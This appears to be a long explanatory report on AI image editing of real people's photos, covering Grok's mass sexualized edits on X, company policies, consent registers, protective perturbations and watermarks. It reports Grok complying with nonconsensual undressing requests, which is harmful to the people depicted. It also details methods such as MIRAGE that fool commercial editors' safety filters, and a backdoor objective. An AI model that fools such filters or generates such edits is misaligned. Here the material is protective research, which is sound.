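A service can look for other evidence of consent, most simply by asking the user. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes how Sora, the company's video app, required users to attest that everyone in an uploaded photo had consented. This reminds honest people to ask and gives the company grounds to ban someone who lied, but it doesn't stop an abuser from lying. A service could also compare the face in the photo with a verified selfie of the account holder. That would help people edit pictures of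 themselves, but it would give the company a record of their faces and couldn't show whether a friend in the picture had agreed.

Refusing a whole category of edits for everyone is easier than checking consent. A company that bans all sexual edits of real people doesn't need to know whether the person pictured consented, and few users lose anything they need. A ban doesn't work for removing a hijab or changing a facial expression, because many people have ordinary reasons to edit their own pictures in these ways.

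### What the companies' rules forbid

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) with the acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), whose name now appears on the rules for Grok.

| | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | November 20, 2026 | December 17, 2024 | August 14, 2026 |
| Sexual edits | No intimate content without consent | No intimate imagery without consent; no sexually explicit content | No undressing of real people; no altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context |
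| Other edits of real people | No use of a likeness without consent if people could take the result for real | No deceptive impersonation; no use of personal data without legally required consent | No deceptive impersonation, defamation or portrayal in a false light |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Education, documentary, science, art, or benefits that clearly outweigh the harm | Official safety testers may bypass safeguards |

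Only SpaceXSI's rules mention undressing. xAI's earlier rules, from January 2025, banned privacy violations and pornographic depictions of a person, so a user could have argued that a bikini picture was allowed. SpaceXSI's ban also doesn't depend on consent, which makes it easier to apply than OpenAI's or Google's.

The rules differ more for pictures of clothed people. A realistic edit that removes a woman's hijab without her consent would break OpenAI's rule, because viewers could mistake it for a real photo. Whether it breaks Google's policy may depend on local privacy law or the user's intent to deceive or harass someone. For the picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying, the false-light clause in SpaceXSI's policy seems a better fit than anything in Google's.

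An earlier, broader rule in OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited editing any real person's picture without their explicit consent. Taken literally, this would ban brightening a group photo without asking everyone in it. The newer wording covers fewer harmless edits, but it may also leave out humiliating edits that are obviously fake, unless they count as harassment or intimate content.

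Google says on its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, including the use of someone's image without consent. Repeat offenders may lose access to Google's AI products or their whole Google account. In its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google acknowledges that Gemini may sometimes produce content it doesn't allow.

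A service's written rules are weak evidence of what it will refuse. When Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing around New Year 2026, xAI's rules already prohibited sexualizing children, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reports.

### Grok inside X

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could also reply to someone else's post and ask Grok's account to alter the photo, and the account would publish the result. They didn't have to save the photo, open another program or upload anything.

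X had better evidence about consent than most services because it knew which account had posted a photo and which account wanted to edit it. If X had accepted such requests only from the person who posted the photo, the strangers replying to Julie Yukari's post would at least have had to copy her picture first. The poster isn't always the person in the photo, but this rule would have been simple and required no analysis of the image.

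Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They analyzed 525,000 of the images with two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualized women.

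The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used a broader definition and got a higher number. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days starting December 29. With help from an AI tool, CCDH counted photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and pictures with sexual fluids. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualized, which gives an estimated three million in total. Of these, 101 in the sample probably showed children, which gives an estimate of more than 23,000 in total.

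The sample is large enough that sampling error barely affects the figure of three million. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

How CCDH defined the images it counted matters more than how it sampled them. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so the three million include pictures of invented people as well as edits of real photos. They also include pictures of people in ordinary swimwear. The estimate shows how much sexualized material Grok produced, but not how many real people had their photos altered without consent.

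On January 8 (January 9 in some reports), X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply. On January 14, X announced "technological measures" to stop the account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that this restriction applied to paying users too. X also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal. PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* reported that the separate Grok app could still generate explicit pictures.

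### What the retests found

The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics compared Grok's output on X before and after the first restriction. In a sample of 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1, about half showed people in minimal clothing. On January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The drop came too early for the January 14 announcement to explain much of it. The limit to paying users, or changes that X hadn't announced, may have caused it. People may also have asked for fewer such pictures, which this kind of count can't distinguish from more refusals.

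The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a Reuters test in which nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating edits. They invented stories in which the person in the photo had not consented. In the first round, on January 14 to 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had written that they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round, on January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance in samples this small.

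ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every request when Reuters gave them the same or nearly the same prompts. Refusing was therefore technically possible in January 2026, and xAI's competitors were already doing it. But the test was easy because the prompts openly described the harm. A real abuser could leave that out or claim to be the person in the photo. In the Guardian's hijab test, ChatGPT and Gemini also made an edit that could seriously harm a real person.

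Other tests found that the new restrictions were narrow. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A reporter at The Verge found that Grok would still undress him in photos he uploaded. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* adds that the Grok website did this without requiring an account, so banning his account would have had no effect there.

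By June, the filters xAI had added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, researchers told WIRED, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation. But Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported that two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November over Grok's sexualized images.

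### Editors without any checks

People who run an open-weight editor at home can skip all of these checks. The operator of a nudification app could check requests but has no reason to refuse them, since the app is meant to undress people in photos. Such apps have existed since about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

Other companies and governments can make these apps harder to get. Apple and Google had removed some of them from their app stores, though neither had removed Grok by the time CCDH published its findings. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). App store removals and bans don't delete models that people have already downloaded.

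The Grok case suggests that refusals by the big services can prevent some abuse, even though an abuser can go elsewhere. Tools for undressing people in photos had been around for years, yet Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The comparison is rough because videos take more work than still pictures, but many of the people who used Grok probably wouldn't have bothered with a less convenient tool.

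### The cost of refusing too much

Most photo edits are harmless, and many involve other people. The reporter for Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) had used such tools to make soccer cards for a son's team and turn photos into coloring pages for parties. A service that required proof of consent would make the reporter get permission from every teammate's family, and one that refused to edit any photo of a child couldn't make the cards at all.

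When abuse is rare, even an accurate filter can refuse far more harmless edits than harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is abusive, and that a filter catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 950 abusive ones and 19,980 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless requests for every abusive one.

If a service wrongly refuses to show someone how a swimsuit would look on her, or to remove a surgical scar from her portrait, she may feel that it treats her body as indecent. OpenAI and Google let users appeal account penalties, but an appeal takes far more effort than the edit.

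Companies also have a commercial reason to refuse less. Joanne Jang of OpenAI, in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, argues for gradually giving users more freedom as the company learns from how people use its tools. This is reasonable for harmless edits that a filter keeps refusing, but harder to justify when users edit photos of other people, because user feedback may not include the victims' complaints.

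### Consent registers

A *consent register* would let people state in advance who may use their likeness. OpenAI built one for Sora, where people could create a "character" from their own face and voice, choose who could use it and withdraw permission at any time. They could see and delete any video that included their character, even other users' drafts. They could also set stricter limits on changes to their appearance and on embarrassing scenes. This is much closer to real consent than asking the uploader to tick a box. But the register covered only characters, and photos uploaded by somebody else went through the separate attestation. OpenAI closed Sora on April 26, 2026.

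In 2025, OpenAI had a form that public figures could use to request that its image generator not depict them. A form like this protects only those who know about it and fill it out. Requiring everyone's permission first would protect more people, but it would also prevent a family from restoring a photo of a grandmother who never registered her consent.

A general register for photo editing is still only an idea. To use one, a service would have to compare every face in uploaded photos with the registered faces. The service would confuse some people with their lookalikes, and the register would be a valuable target for anyone who wanted to identify strangers. The service would also have to distinguish between kinds of edits, since someone may be happy for friends to change the background of her photo but not her clothes.

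### Protection that developers would support

Salman and colleagues proposed a different kind of cooperation in the PhotoGuard paper, in which developers would offer a tool that lets people and photo-sharing sites add perturbations to photos to protect them from the developers' own models. A developer can calculate these perturbations precisely even if its model is secret, so photo owners wouldn't have to compute them on a substitute model and rely on them to work on the real one.

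The developers would also train their future models to respond to the old perturbations. Salman and colleagues call this planting a *backdoor*, which means training a model to behave differently when its input contains a hidden pattern. They don't give a training procedure, but a simple version could look like this:

minimize L_edit(x) + λ · ‖f(x + δ) − x_gray‖²

The first term trains the new model f to edit ordinary photos well. The second trains it to produce a gray picture when the photo carries an old perturbation δ, and λ sets the weight of this second term. A perturbation added to a photo in 2026 would then still work against an editing model from 2030.

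Salman and colleagues argue that the usual arms race doesn't apply here, because the developer who builds the model also designs the perturbation and wants it to work. They suggest that governments may have to encourage or compel developers to take part.

The argument holds only for developers who cooperate. An abuser could still use a competitor's model, an older open-weight one or a copy retrained to ignore the pattern. Purification would also remain a threat because it removes the pattern that triggers the backdoor. Anyone could also protect a photo that isn't theirs, so a politician's staff might add the pattern to official pictures to hinder satire. The rules and system cards of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI don't mention any such tool.

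A machine-readable "do not edit" label would be simpler than a backdoor because it wouldn't require changing the model. The owner would attach a standard label to the photo, and a hosted service could add a check for it to the filters it already runs before editing. But the three companies' rules don't commit them to honoring such a label, and it wouldn't stop edits by a service that ignores it. MIRAGE adds a perturbation to the photo to try to make commercial editors' existing safety checks reject it, which doesn't require the companies to agree on a signal.

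## Perturbations that make commercial editors refuse a photo

MIRAGE, which Nasery and colleagues published in June 2026, exploits the safety checks that commercial editors use to refuse photos that look pornographic. Its perturbation makes these checks flag an ordinary photo as prohibited, while people still see the original picture. If it works, the service refuses any edit of the photo, including harmless ones.

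Photo owners can't calculate a perturbation directly on the companies' editing models, because those models are secret. MIRAGE has no access to the companies' safety filters either, but Nasery and colleagues argue that filters are easier to fool from outside because they all serve a similar purpose, while editing models differ widely in design.

### Making a photo resemble prohibited content

MIRAGE targets the filter that checks the uploaded photo. Such filters often turn a picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that mainly captures what the picture shows. An embedding holds less detail than a latent, which can be used to rebuild the photo, so two different photos of dogs have similar embeddings. Models such as CLIP also turn text into embeddings, and the embedding of "a photo of a dog" is close to those of both pictures.

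The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but in a made-up example with two, a vacation photo has the embedding (4, 1) and a pornographic picture has (1, 4). Their cosine is 8/17, or about 0.47. A perturbation that moves the vacation photo's embedding to (3, 3) raises the cosine to about 0.86. A filter that refuses any photo whose cosine with the pornographic picture is above 0.8 would then refuse the vacation photo.

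MIRAGE does this with several open models at once. For each model Fᵢ, it calculates the photo's average similarity to a set T of prohibited examples, then searches for the perturbation that gives the highest total:

φᵢ(x + δ) = average of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y)) over all y in T

maximize φ₁(x + δ) + φ₂(x + δ) + … + φₙ(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Nasery and colleagues chose the examples from content that OpenAI, Google and xAI all prohibit. The main version of MIRAGE uses five pictures and three texts, all sexually explicit.

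The group of models is called an *ensemble*. A single model would probably be a poor substitute for a company's secret filter. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this when they studied the same mechanism as an attack on services. They calculated perturbations against each of four open-weight safety filters and tested them on the other three. With a budget of 16/255, the perturbations made the intended filter reject harmless pictures in 76% to 86% of cases, but made the other filters reject them in only 0.7% to 3.7%. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks that compute the embeddings, which vary from filter to filter.

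MIRAGE's ensemble has eight models. Most resemble CLIP, one was trained on images alone, and one is an open safety filter that directly scores how sexual a picture is. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one model raises only that model's term in the objective, so the search favors patterns that work on most of the models. These patterns are more likely to work on a filter the photo's owner has never seen.

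Large photos need an extra step. Most embedding models read small pictures, typically 224 or 336 pixels on a side. If the search used only a shrunken copy of the photo, the result would not protect the full-size version well. MIRAGE therefore also uses 16 random crops at the original resolution and averages the eight that most resemble the prohibited examples:

φᵢ(whole photo, shrunk) + λ · (average of φᵢ over the eight best crops)

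Here λ sets how much the crops count. As in several earlier methods, the search also blurs, crops, shrinks, flips or compresses the photo at random. To save memory, it skips some of the models at each step and estimates their gradients from the last two it calculated. Protecting one 1024-by-1024-pixel picture with 5,000 steps takes 15 minutes on a data-center graphics processor, much longer than the other methods need for a picture of moderate size.

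### Results on GPT-Image-2, Gemini and Grok

Nasery and colleagues tested MIRAGE on 100 pictures from an image-editing benchmark, with the benchmark's instructions, and on 48 photos of people, with a request to put the person in an office. On June 10, 2026, they sent the protected pictures to the developer versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. All methods had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

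For MIRAGE, Nasery and colleagues counted how often the service refused. PhotoGuard, BlurGuard and TDAE (which is designed to transfer between editors) are meant to spoil the edit, so the researchers had an AI model judge whether the edit had failed. Square Attack is a general search method that repeatedly queries a model and keeps the changes that help. Here it queried OpenAI's public moderation service, and the researchers again counted refusals.

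| Protection | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Square Attack | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The older methods hardly worked on commercial editors, although the published examples show them spoiling edits on the small FLUX.2 model that Nasery and colleagues used to calculate the perturbations. Even the low percentages may overstate the methods' effect, because the comparison doesn't include a failure rate for unprotected photos.

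This problem affects MIRAGE's results less. The requests were harmless, and the services rarely refused to edit photos altered by Square Attack, so nearly all the refusals must be due to MIRAGE's perturbation.

The four older methods don't represent every earlier protection. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* lists two others, aimed at different kinds of misuse, that researchers also tested on commercial services. DORMANT, which was tested on six services, is meant to stop someone from animating a person's photo. IDProtector is meant to stop tools from generating new pictures of a person from a reference photo.

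MIRAGE did best on photos of people. All three services refused all 48 of them at this budget, so the failures came from the benchmark pictures, about 17 of 100 on Gemini and 9 on Grok. A picture of a person may be easier to push toward sexual content than a picture of a building.

The test is weaker evidence that MIRAGE blocks every possible instruction, because each picture came with only one. Some filters examine the photo and the text together, so the wording could affect whether they refuse. When Shi and colleagues tried ten new requests per picture, their perturbations worked less often than with the requests used in the search, where they succeeded at least 95% of the time at the same budget. The developer versions may also have different checks from the ChatGPT app or Grok's account on X, where strangers altered Julie Yukari's photo.

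Nasery and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The following refusal rates are for the photos of people at a smaller budget of 8/255.

| Version of MIRAGE | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 90% | 69% | 75% |
| Six models | 90% | 63% | 77% |
| Four models | 77% | 58% | 52% |
| No crops | 67% | 63% | 17% |
| Violent examples in place of sexual ones | 33% | 2% | 62% |

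The crops made a very large difference on Grok and a small one on Gemini. Six models worked about as well as eight, so adding many more would probably not help much.

### Visible noise and attempts to get around the refusal

A less visible perturbation protects far fewer photos. At a budget of 4/255, GPT-Image-2 refused half of the photos of people, Grok 23% and Gemini 17%. At 2/255, none refused more than about 7%. VETO needed only 4/255, but its developers had a copy of the editing model.

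Nasery and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible in their conclusion but acknowledge that larger budgets leave visible artifacts. Shi and colleagues also describe their own, similar perturbations as imperceptible, but measured an LPIPS from the original of 0.21 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.31 at 16/255. Even the lower figure is as high as SRIM's. People who want a flattering portrait may not accept that much noise.

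The protection holds up well when nobody is trying to remove it. Blurring, JPEG compression, shrinking and a simulated screenshot didn't prevent any refusals among the 48 photos of people. The lowest refusal rate after ordinary processing was about 72%, on GPT-Image-2, when Nasery and colleagues imitated how a social network prepares a preview picture.

Deliberately processing the photo with other AI models can weaken the protection much more. The most effective such attack cut refusals to roughly one in ten or fewer, but it also altered the photo, so some of the edits no longer looked like the same person, most often on GPT-Image-2. Purification was less effective, and the services still refused 56% to 78% of the photos afterward.

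Open-weight editors don't run a company's check that the perturbation could trigger, so Nasery and colleagues also added a PhotoGuard-style term targeting a FLUX model to MIRAGE's objective. In their examples, the commercial services refused the photo and the FLUX model produced a degraded edit. They published no success rates for the combination, and the photo's owner would have to guess which open model the abuser will use.

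MIRAGE is therefore best suited to stopping people who type a request into a commercial service and give up when it refuses.

### What happens when a company changes its filter

MIRAGE relies on a filter making a mistake, which the company can correct at any time. Grok's refusal rate for protected photos fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June, possibly because xAI updated its system without announcing it. An owner therefore can't tell from the June 10 results whether a photo is still protected.

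Nasery and colleagues think the companies' incentives favor the photo's owner. A harmful edit can lead to lawsuits and bad press, while refusing a harmless one does them little harm, so companies have reason to keep their filters strict. This explains why filters refuse some harmless edits, but not why a company would leave a known weakness in place.

Shi and colleagues describe how a competitor could use the same weakness against a company by posting altered pictures of pets and landscapes online. People who downloaded the pictures would find the company's service refusing to work with them, and after enough unexplained refusals, they would stop trusting it. Shi and colleagues want filters that resist both manipulation that gets harmful pictures accepted and manipulation that gets harmless ones rejected. A company that followed this advice might train its filter on perturbed harmless photos,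 which would weaken MIRAGE even if the company had nothing against protecting people's pictures. Such training worked well in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on MIRAGE with a commercial filter.

The editors have changed too. The Gemini model in the test, also known as Nano Banana 2, has at least two successors. Alessio and Segaran (2026) announced the latest in December in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*, and Keverenge (2026), in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds*, mentions a version 2.1 before it. OpenAI now has Images 2.5. There seems to be no retest of MIRAGE on these editors and no public reply from any of the three companies. The protection may still work on new editors, because a company can replace the model and keep the same filter.

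### Side effects for the owner

The test directly measured only one drawback, the loss of legitimate edits. The services refused even the harmless edit of putting someone in an office for every protected photo of a person at 16/255. Owners can keep an unprotected original for their own use, but a friend who wants to brighten the posted copy would have to ask the owner for the original.

People could add MIRAGE's perturbation to pictures that aren't theirs, as they could with a backdoor pattern. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that SPIN could disrupt legitimate editing too, and encourage people to use it only on images they own or have permission to protect.

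The refusals may also extend beyond editing. Shi and colleagues' test included ordinary questions about a picture, such as what a sign in it said. If commercial chatbots use similar filters for such questions, they might refuse to describe a protected photo to a blind person. Users who upload several protected photos might even look like repeat offenders and lose their accounts. Shi and colleagues mention that services may escalate enforcement after false alarms, but they didn't test this.

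When the owner posts the photo, the social network's filter might mistake it for sexual content and hide it, remove it or flag the account. Nobody appears to have measured how often this would happen on a real platform, so the available evidence comes from open filters. When Shi and colleagues perturbed harmless pictures to get a sexual label, one filter assigned them to sex-related crimes 80% of the time, and another labeled them sexual content 77% of the time. Compressing the photo during upload probably wouldn't prevent this, because MIRAGE's perturbation is designed to survive compression.

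Making the photo resemble violence would avoid the sexual label, but it gave much weaker protection on GPT-Image-2 and almost none on Gemini. A platform might also remove violent pictures. The most serious false alarm would involve a photo of a child, which a platform might treat as suspected abuse material if its filter detected both a child and sexual content.

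## Watermarks in original photos and in edited images

A watermark helps people find out later where a picture came from or what happened to it, but unlike MIRAGE and the other perturbations, it doesn't stop or spoil an edit.

People use watermarks for three purposes. A photo's owner can add a mark that survives editing, so that a detector can link an altered copy to the original. The owner can also add a fragile mark that breaks where someone changes the picture, revealing the change. A company that runs an AI image editor can mark every image the editor produces to show that AI was involved.

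An owner's watermark could help in the kidnapping scams that the FBI described, because if it survived the edit, the family could find out that the "hostage photo" came from an old post. A watermark would have helped someone like Julie Yukari much less, since nobody thought her nudified pictures were real.

### How networks learn to hide a message

Most recent methods for marking a finished photo train two neural networks together. The watermark encoder W takes a photo x and a message m, which is a string of zeros and ones, and produces a nearly identical photo. The watermark decoder R tries to read the message back. Both are separate from the encoder and decoder inside an editor. Between the two steps, the training software distorts the photo at random, for example by cropping or compressing it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trains its own watermark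 this way. In simplified form, the goal is:

minimize the average of ℓ(R(τ(W(x, m))), m) over x, m and τ, subject to d(x, W(x, m)) ≤ ε

Here τ is the random distortion, ℓ measures the errors in the message, and d measures how different the marked photo looks from the original. ε limits this visible difference, not the change in each pixel value.

This resembles the search for a protective perturbation, but watermarking is easier because the decoder learns to detect the exact pattern that the encoder adds, while a perturbation has to disrupt a model that wasn't trained to respond to it.

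Developers still have to compromise, because a stronger pattern survives more distortion and can carry a longer message but is easier to see. Gowal and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in marked and unmarked images, and collected 10,000 ratings for each of several methods. StegaStamp, an older method that resists noise and compression very well, left the most visible flaws. One version of Adobe's TrustMark did well on automatic scores such as PSNR but poorly with human raters.

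### Marks that survive editing

TrustMark, VINE and Watermark Anything all work on finished photos, so a photo's owner can use them. TrustMark hides 100 bits. Watermark Anything hides only 32 bits but can mark separate areas of a picture. VINE puts its pattern into low frequencies because AI editing tends to remove fine detail.

Tang and Bharati included these three methods in their PREEMPT tests, along with Robust-Wide, which is designed to survive instruction editing. The table shows the average share of bits each decoder read correctly. Guessing would get about 50%.

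| Watermark | After cropping | After a left-right flip | After one AI edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-Wide | 53.9% | 45.2% | 97.1% |
| VINE | 50.4% | 46.5% | 90.3% |
| TrustMark | 100% | 99.9% | 86.9% |
| Watermark Anything | 100% | 100% | 81.7% |

The two methods that did best after an AI edit lost their messages completely when someone cropped or flipped the photo. Anyone checking a photo can flip it back to try to read the message, but missing edges are harder to restore. An abuser who crops a picture, perhaps only to make it fit in a post, could erase either watermark. TrustMark and Watermark Anything are therefore more practical for an owner, even though the AI edit damaged them more. The edits were made with InstructPix2Pix, so newer editors may do more or less damage.

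Results also depend on which distortions researchers choose. TrustMark performed almost perfectly in Tang and Bharati's cropping and flipping tests, but Gowal and colleagues used a wider range of geometric changes. With a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, the better of two TrustMark versions detected only 41% of the marked ones after these changes. Watermark Anything detected 84%, and the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners detected 99.98%. Google's team chose the test's 30 types of distortion while developing SynthID, which may have given SynthID an advantage.

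### How many matching bits are enough

After one AI edit, TrustMark's decoder reads about 87 of the 100 bits correctly. To judge whether this is good evidence that the photo carries the watermark, an owner needs to know how often an unmarked photo would match the message this well by chance.

If the decoder's output for an unmarked photo is like a series of coin flips, each bit has a 50% chance of matching. The probability that at least k of n bits match is then:

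P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n bits match. For TrustMark, with n = 100 and k = 87, the probability is about 7 in 10¹⁵. Watermark Anything keeps about 26 of 32 bits, and about 1 in 3,700 possible messages (1,149,017 of 4,294,967,296) match at least that well.

At a false match rate of one in 3,700, a match is good evidence when a woman checks one suspicious picture for her own mark, but poor evidence in a large search. A social network that checked a billion unmarked photos for her message would get about 268,000 false matches. If it compared a single unmarked photo with the messages of 10,000 different owners, it would get two or three false matches on average. With TrustMark, checking a billion unmarked photos for one message would probably produce no false matches.

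These calculations set the threshold at the average result, so many edited photos would fall below it. Catching more of them requires a lower threshold, which TrustMark can use without many false matches because its message is longer. At 75 of 100 bits, only about one unmarked photo in 3.5 million would match by chance. Lowering Watermark Anything's threshold to 20 of 32 bits would falsely match about one unmarked photo in nine. Detection also depends on the kind of edit. After a change of artistic style, Watermark Anything kept only about 23 bits, and about 1% of unmarked photos would match at least that many by chance.

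The coin-flip assumption is also too simple. Gowal and colleagues warn that a decoder's bits usually don't behave like fair coins. A decoder might, for example, tend to read a one in a certain position whenever a photo has a bright sky. They recommend running the detector on a collection of n unmarked images and calculating:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high as the photo) / (n + 1)

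This requires no assumption about individual bits, but it can't confirm extremely small probabilities. With 10,000 unmarked images, p can't be lower than 1 in 10,001. Checking a figure of 7 in 10¹⁵ would take more than 100 trillion images, which nobody can collect, so the figure is only as reliable as the coin-flip model.

### Detecting a mark without reading its message

A detector can show with near certainty that a photo carries a particular mark and still fail to read the exact message. If each of TrustMark's 100 bits has an 86.9% chance of being right after an edit, and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.869¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1.3 million. For Watermark Anything's 32 bits, it is about 1 in 640.

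An owner who wants to know whether a picture comes from her photo can compare the decoded bits with her own message, and 87 matching bits are plenty. A platform that wants to know whose photo it is has no message to compare with, so it must either read the message exactly or search a register of all the messages in use for the closest match.

Error correction uses some of the bits for redundancy, which makes it more likely that the decoder reads the message exactly. In a simple scheme, the 100 bits would carry a 20-bit message with each bit repeated five times, and the decoder would take a majority vote for each bit. At TrustMark's error rate, each vote would be wrong about 1.8% of the time, and the decoder would recover the whole message correctly about 69% of the time. However, 20 bits allow only about a million different messages. Tang and Bharati turned off TrustMark's own error correction,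 so in normal use it should recover exact messages more often than their figures imply.

Some methods avoid the problem by separating the two tasks. SynthID uses one output to detect a mark and others to read its message. Watermark Anything also has a separate detection output. In Gowal and colleagues' test, this output detected about 91% of the marked images after random distortions, while counting matching bits detected about 81%.

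### Marks that reveal what changed

If a photo was given a fragile watermark and part of the mark is missing, someone has probably changed that part of the photo. A mark that breaks too easily is useless, though, because it would also flag every photo that a website had compressed.

FaceSigns, a 2022 method for detecting manipulated faces, uses a *semi-fragile* watermark. Its decoder is trained to read the watermark's message after harmless changes such as compression, and to fail once someone has altered the face. A checker can then treat an unreadable message as a sign of manipulation.

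This works only if the checker knows that the photo originally had a mark. A news agency that marks all its portraits, for example, could use FaceSigns to check a picture that supposedly came from its archive. But most photos online never had a mark, so a stranger who sees an unmarked portrait on social media can't tell from the missing mark whether someone altered it.

EditGuard, from 2024, can show where a photo was changed. It hides a message that identifies the owner, along with a plain picture that the checker knows in advance. When someone replaces part of the photo, the hidden picture no longer comes out correctly there, so the checker can map the altered area by comparing it with the expected picture. Watermark Anything can be used similarly, because its detector marks the areas of a picture that still carry the watermark.

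Such maps are most useful when an editor leaves some of the original pixels unchanged. If an abuser keeps a woman's face and generates a new body, the face might still carry the mark while the body doesn't. But many AI editors send the whole photo through their encoder and decoder, which slightly changes every pixel. EditGuard's map might then show the entire picture as altered, even if the user only asked for a different coat. A mark robust enough to survive this process could also survive in the coat, which would hide the change.

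### Marks that editing services add

A service can add its mark to the finished picture or build it into the generation process. Stable Signature builds it in by retraining the decoder that turns a latent into pixels, so that every picture the decoder produces carries the same message. Edited pictures pass through the decoder as new ones do, so they also get the mark. But someone who runs an open-weight editor can replace the marked decoder with an ordinary one.

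Tree-Ring hides a pattern of concentric rings in the frequencies of the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The detector runs the generation process backward to estimate a picture's starting noise, then checks it for the rings. The rings carry no message, so the method can only detect whether the mark is present. It suits new pictures better than edits, because many edits start from a partly noised photo instead of pure noise.

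Google adds its SynthID watermark to an image after generating it. Gowal and colleagues explain that this lets the company use one watermark for all its models, including future ones, while a built-in watermark depends on the design of a particular model. Checking an image for the watermark is also faster than with methods such as Tree-Ring, which reverse the diffusion process. Speed matters because Google expects to check images far more often than it creates them.

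In 2026, watermarks became common in the largest commercial editors, and the public can now check for some of them.

| Company and products | Watermark | Where the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini, Imagen | SynthID | SynthID Detector, Search, Gemini app, Chrome |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT and the developer version | SynthID, since May 2026 | SynthID Detector, OpenAI's verification page |
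| Meta: Muse Image | Content Seal, since July 2026 | Meta's own checker |

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on October 7, 2026, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). The detector also covers content from the chip maker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says Apple will follow soon. Google has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023. xAI, which makes Grok, isn't on the list of partners, so a negative result doesn't show whether Grok edited a picture.

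OpenAI's verification page checks for SynthID and signed metadata, but only recognizes content from the company's own tools. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI uses both because a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while metadata can hold more information. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, points out that the page can't recognize pictures OpenAI's models made before the company introduced watermarks.

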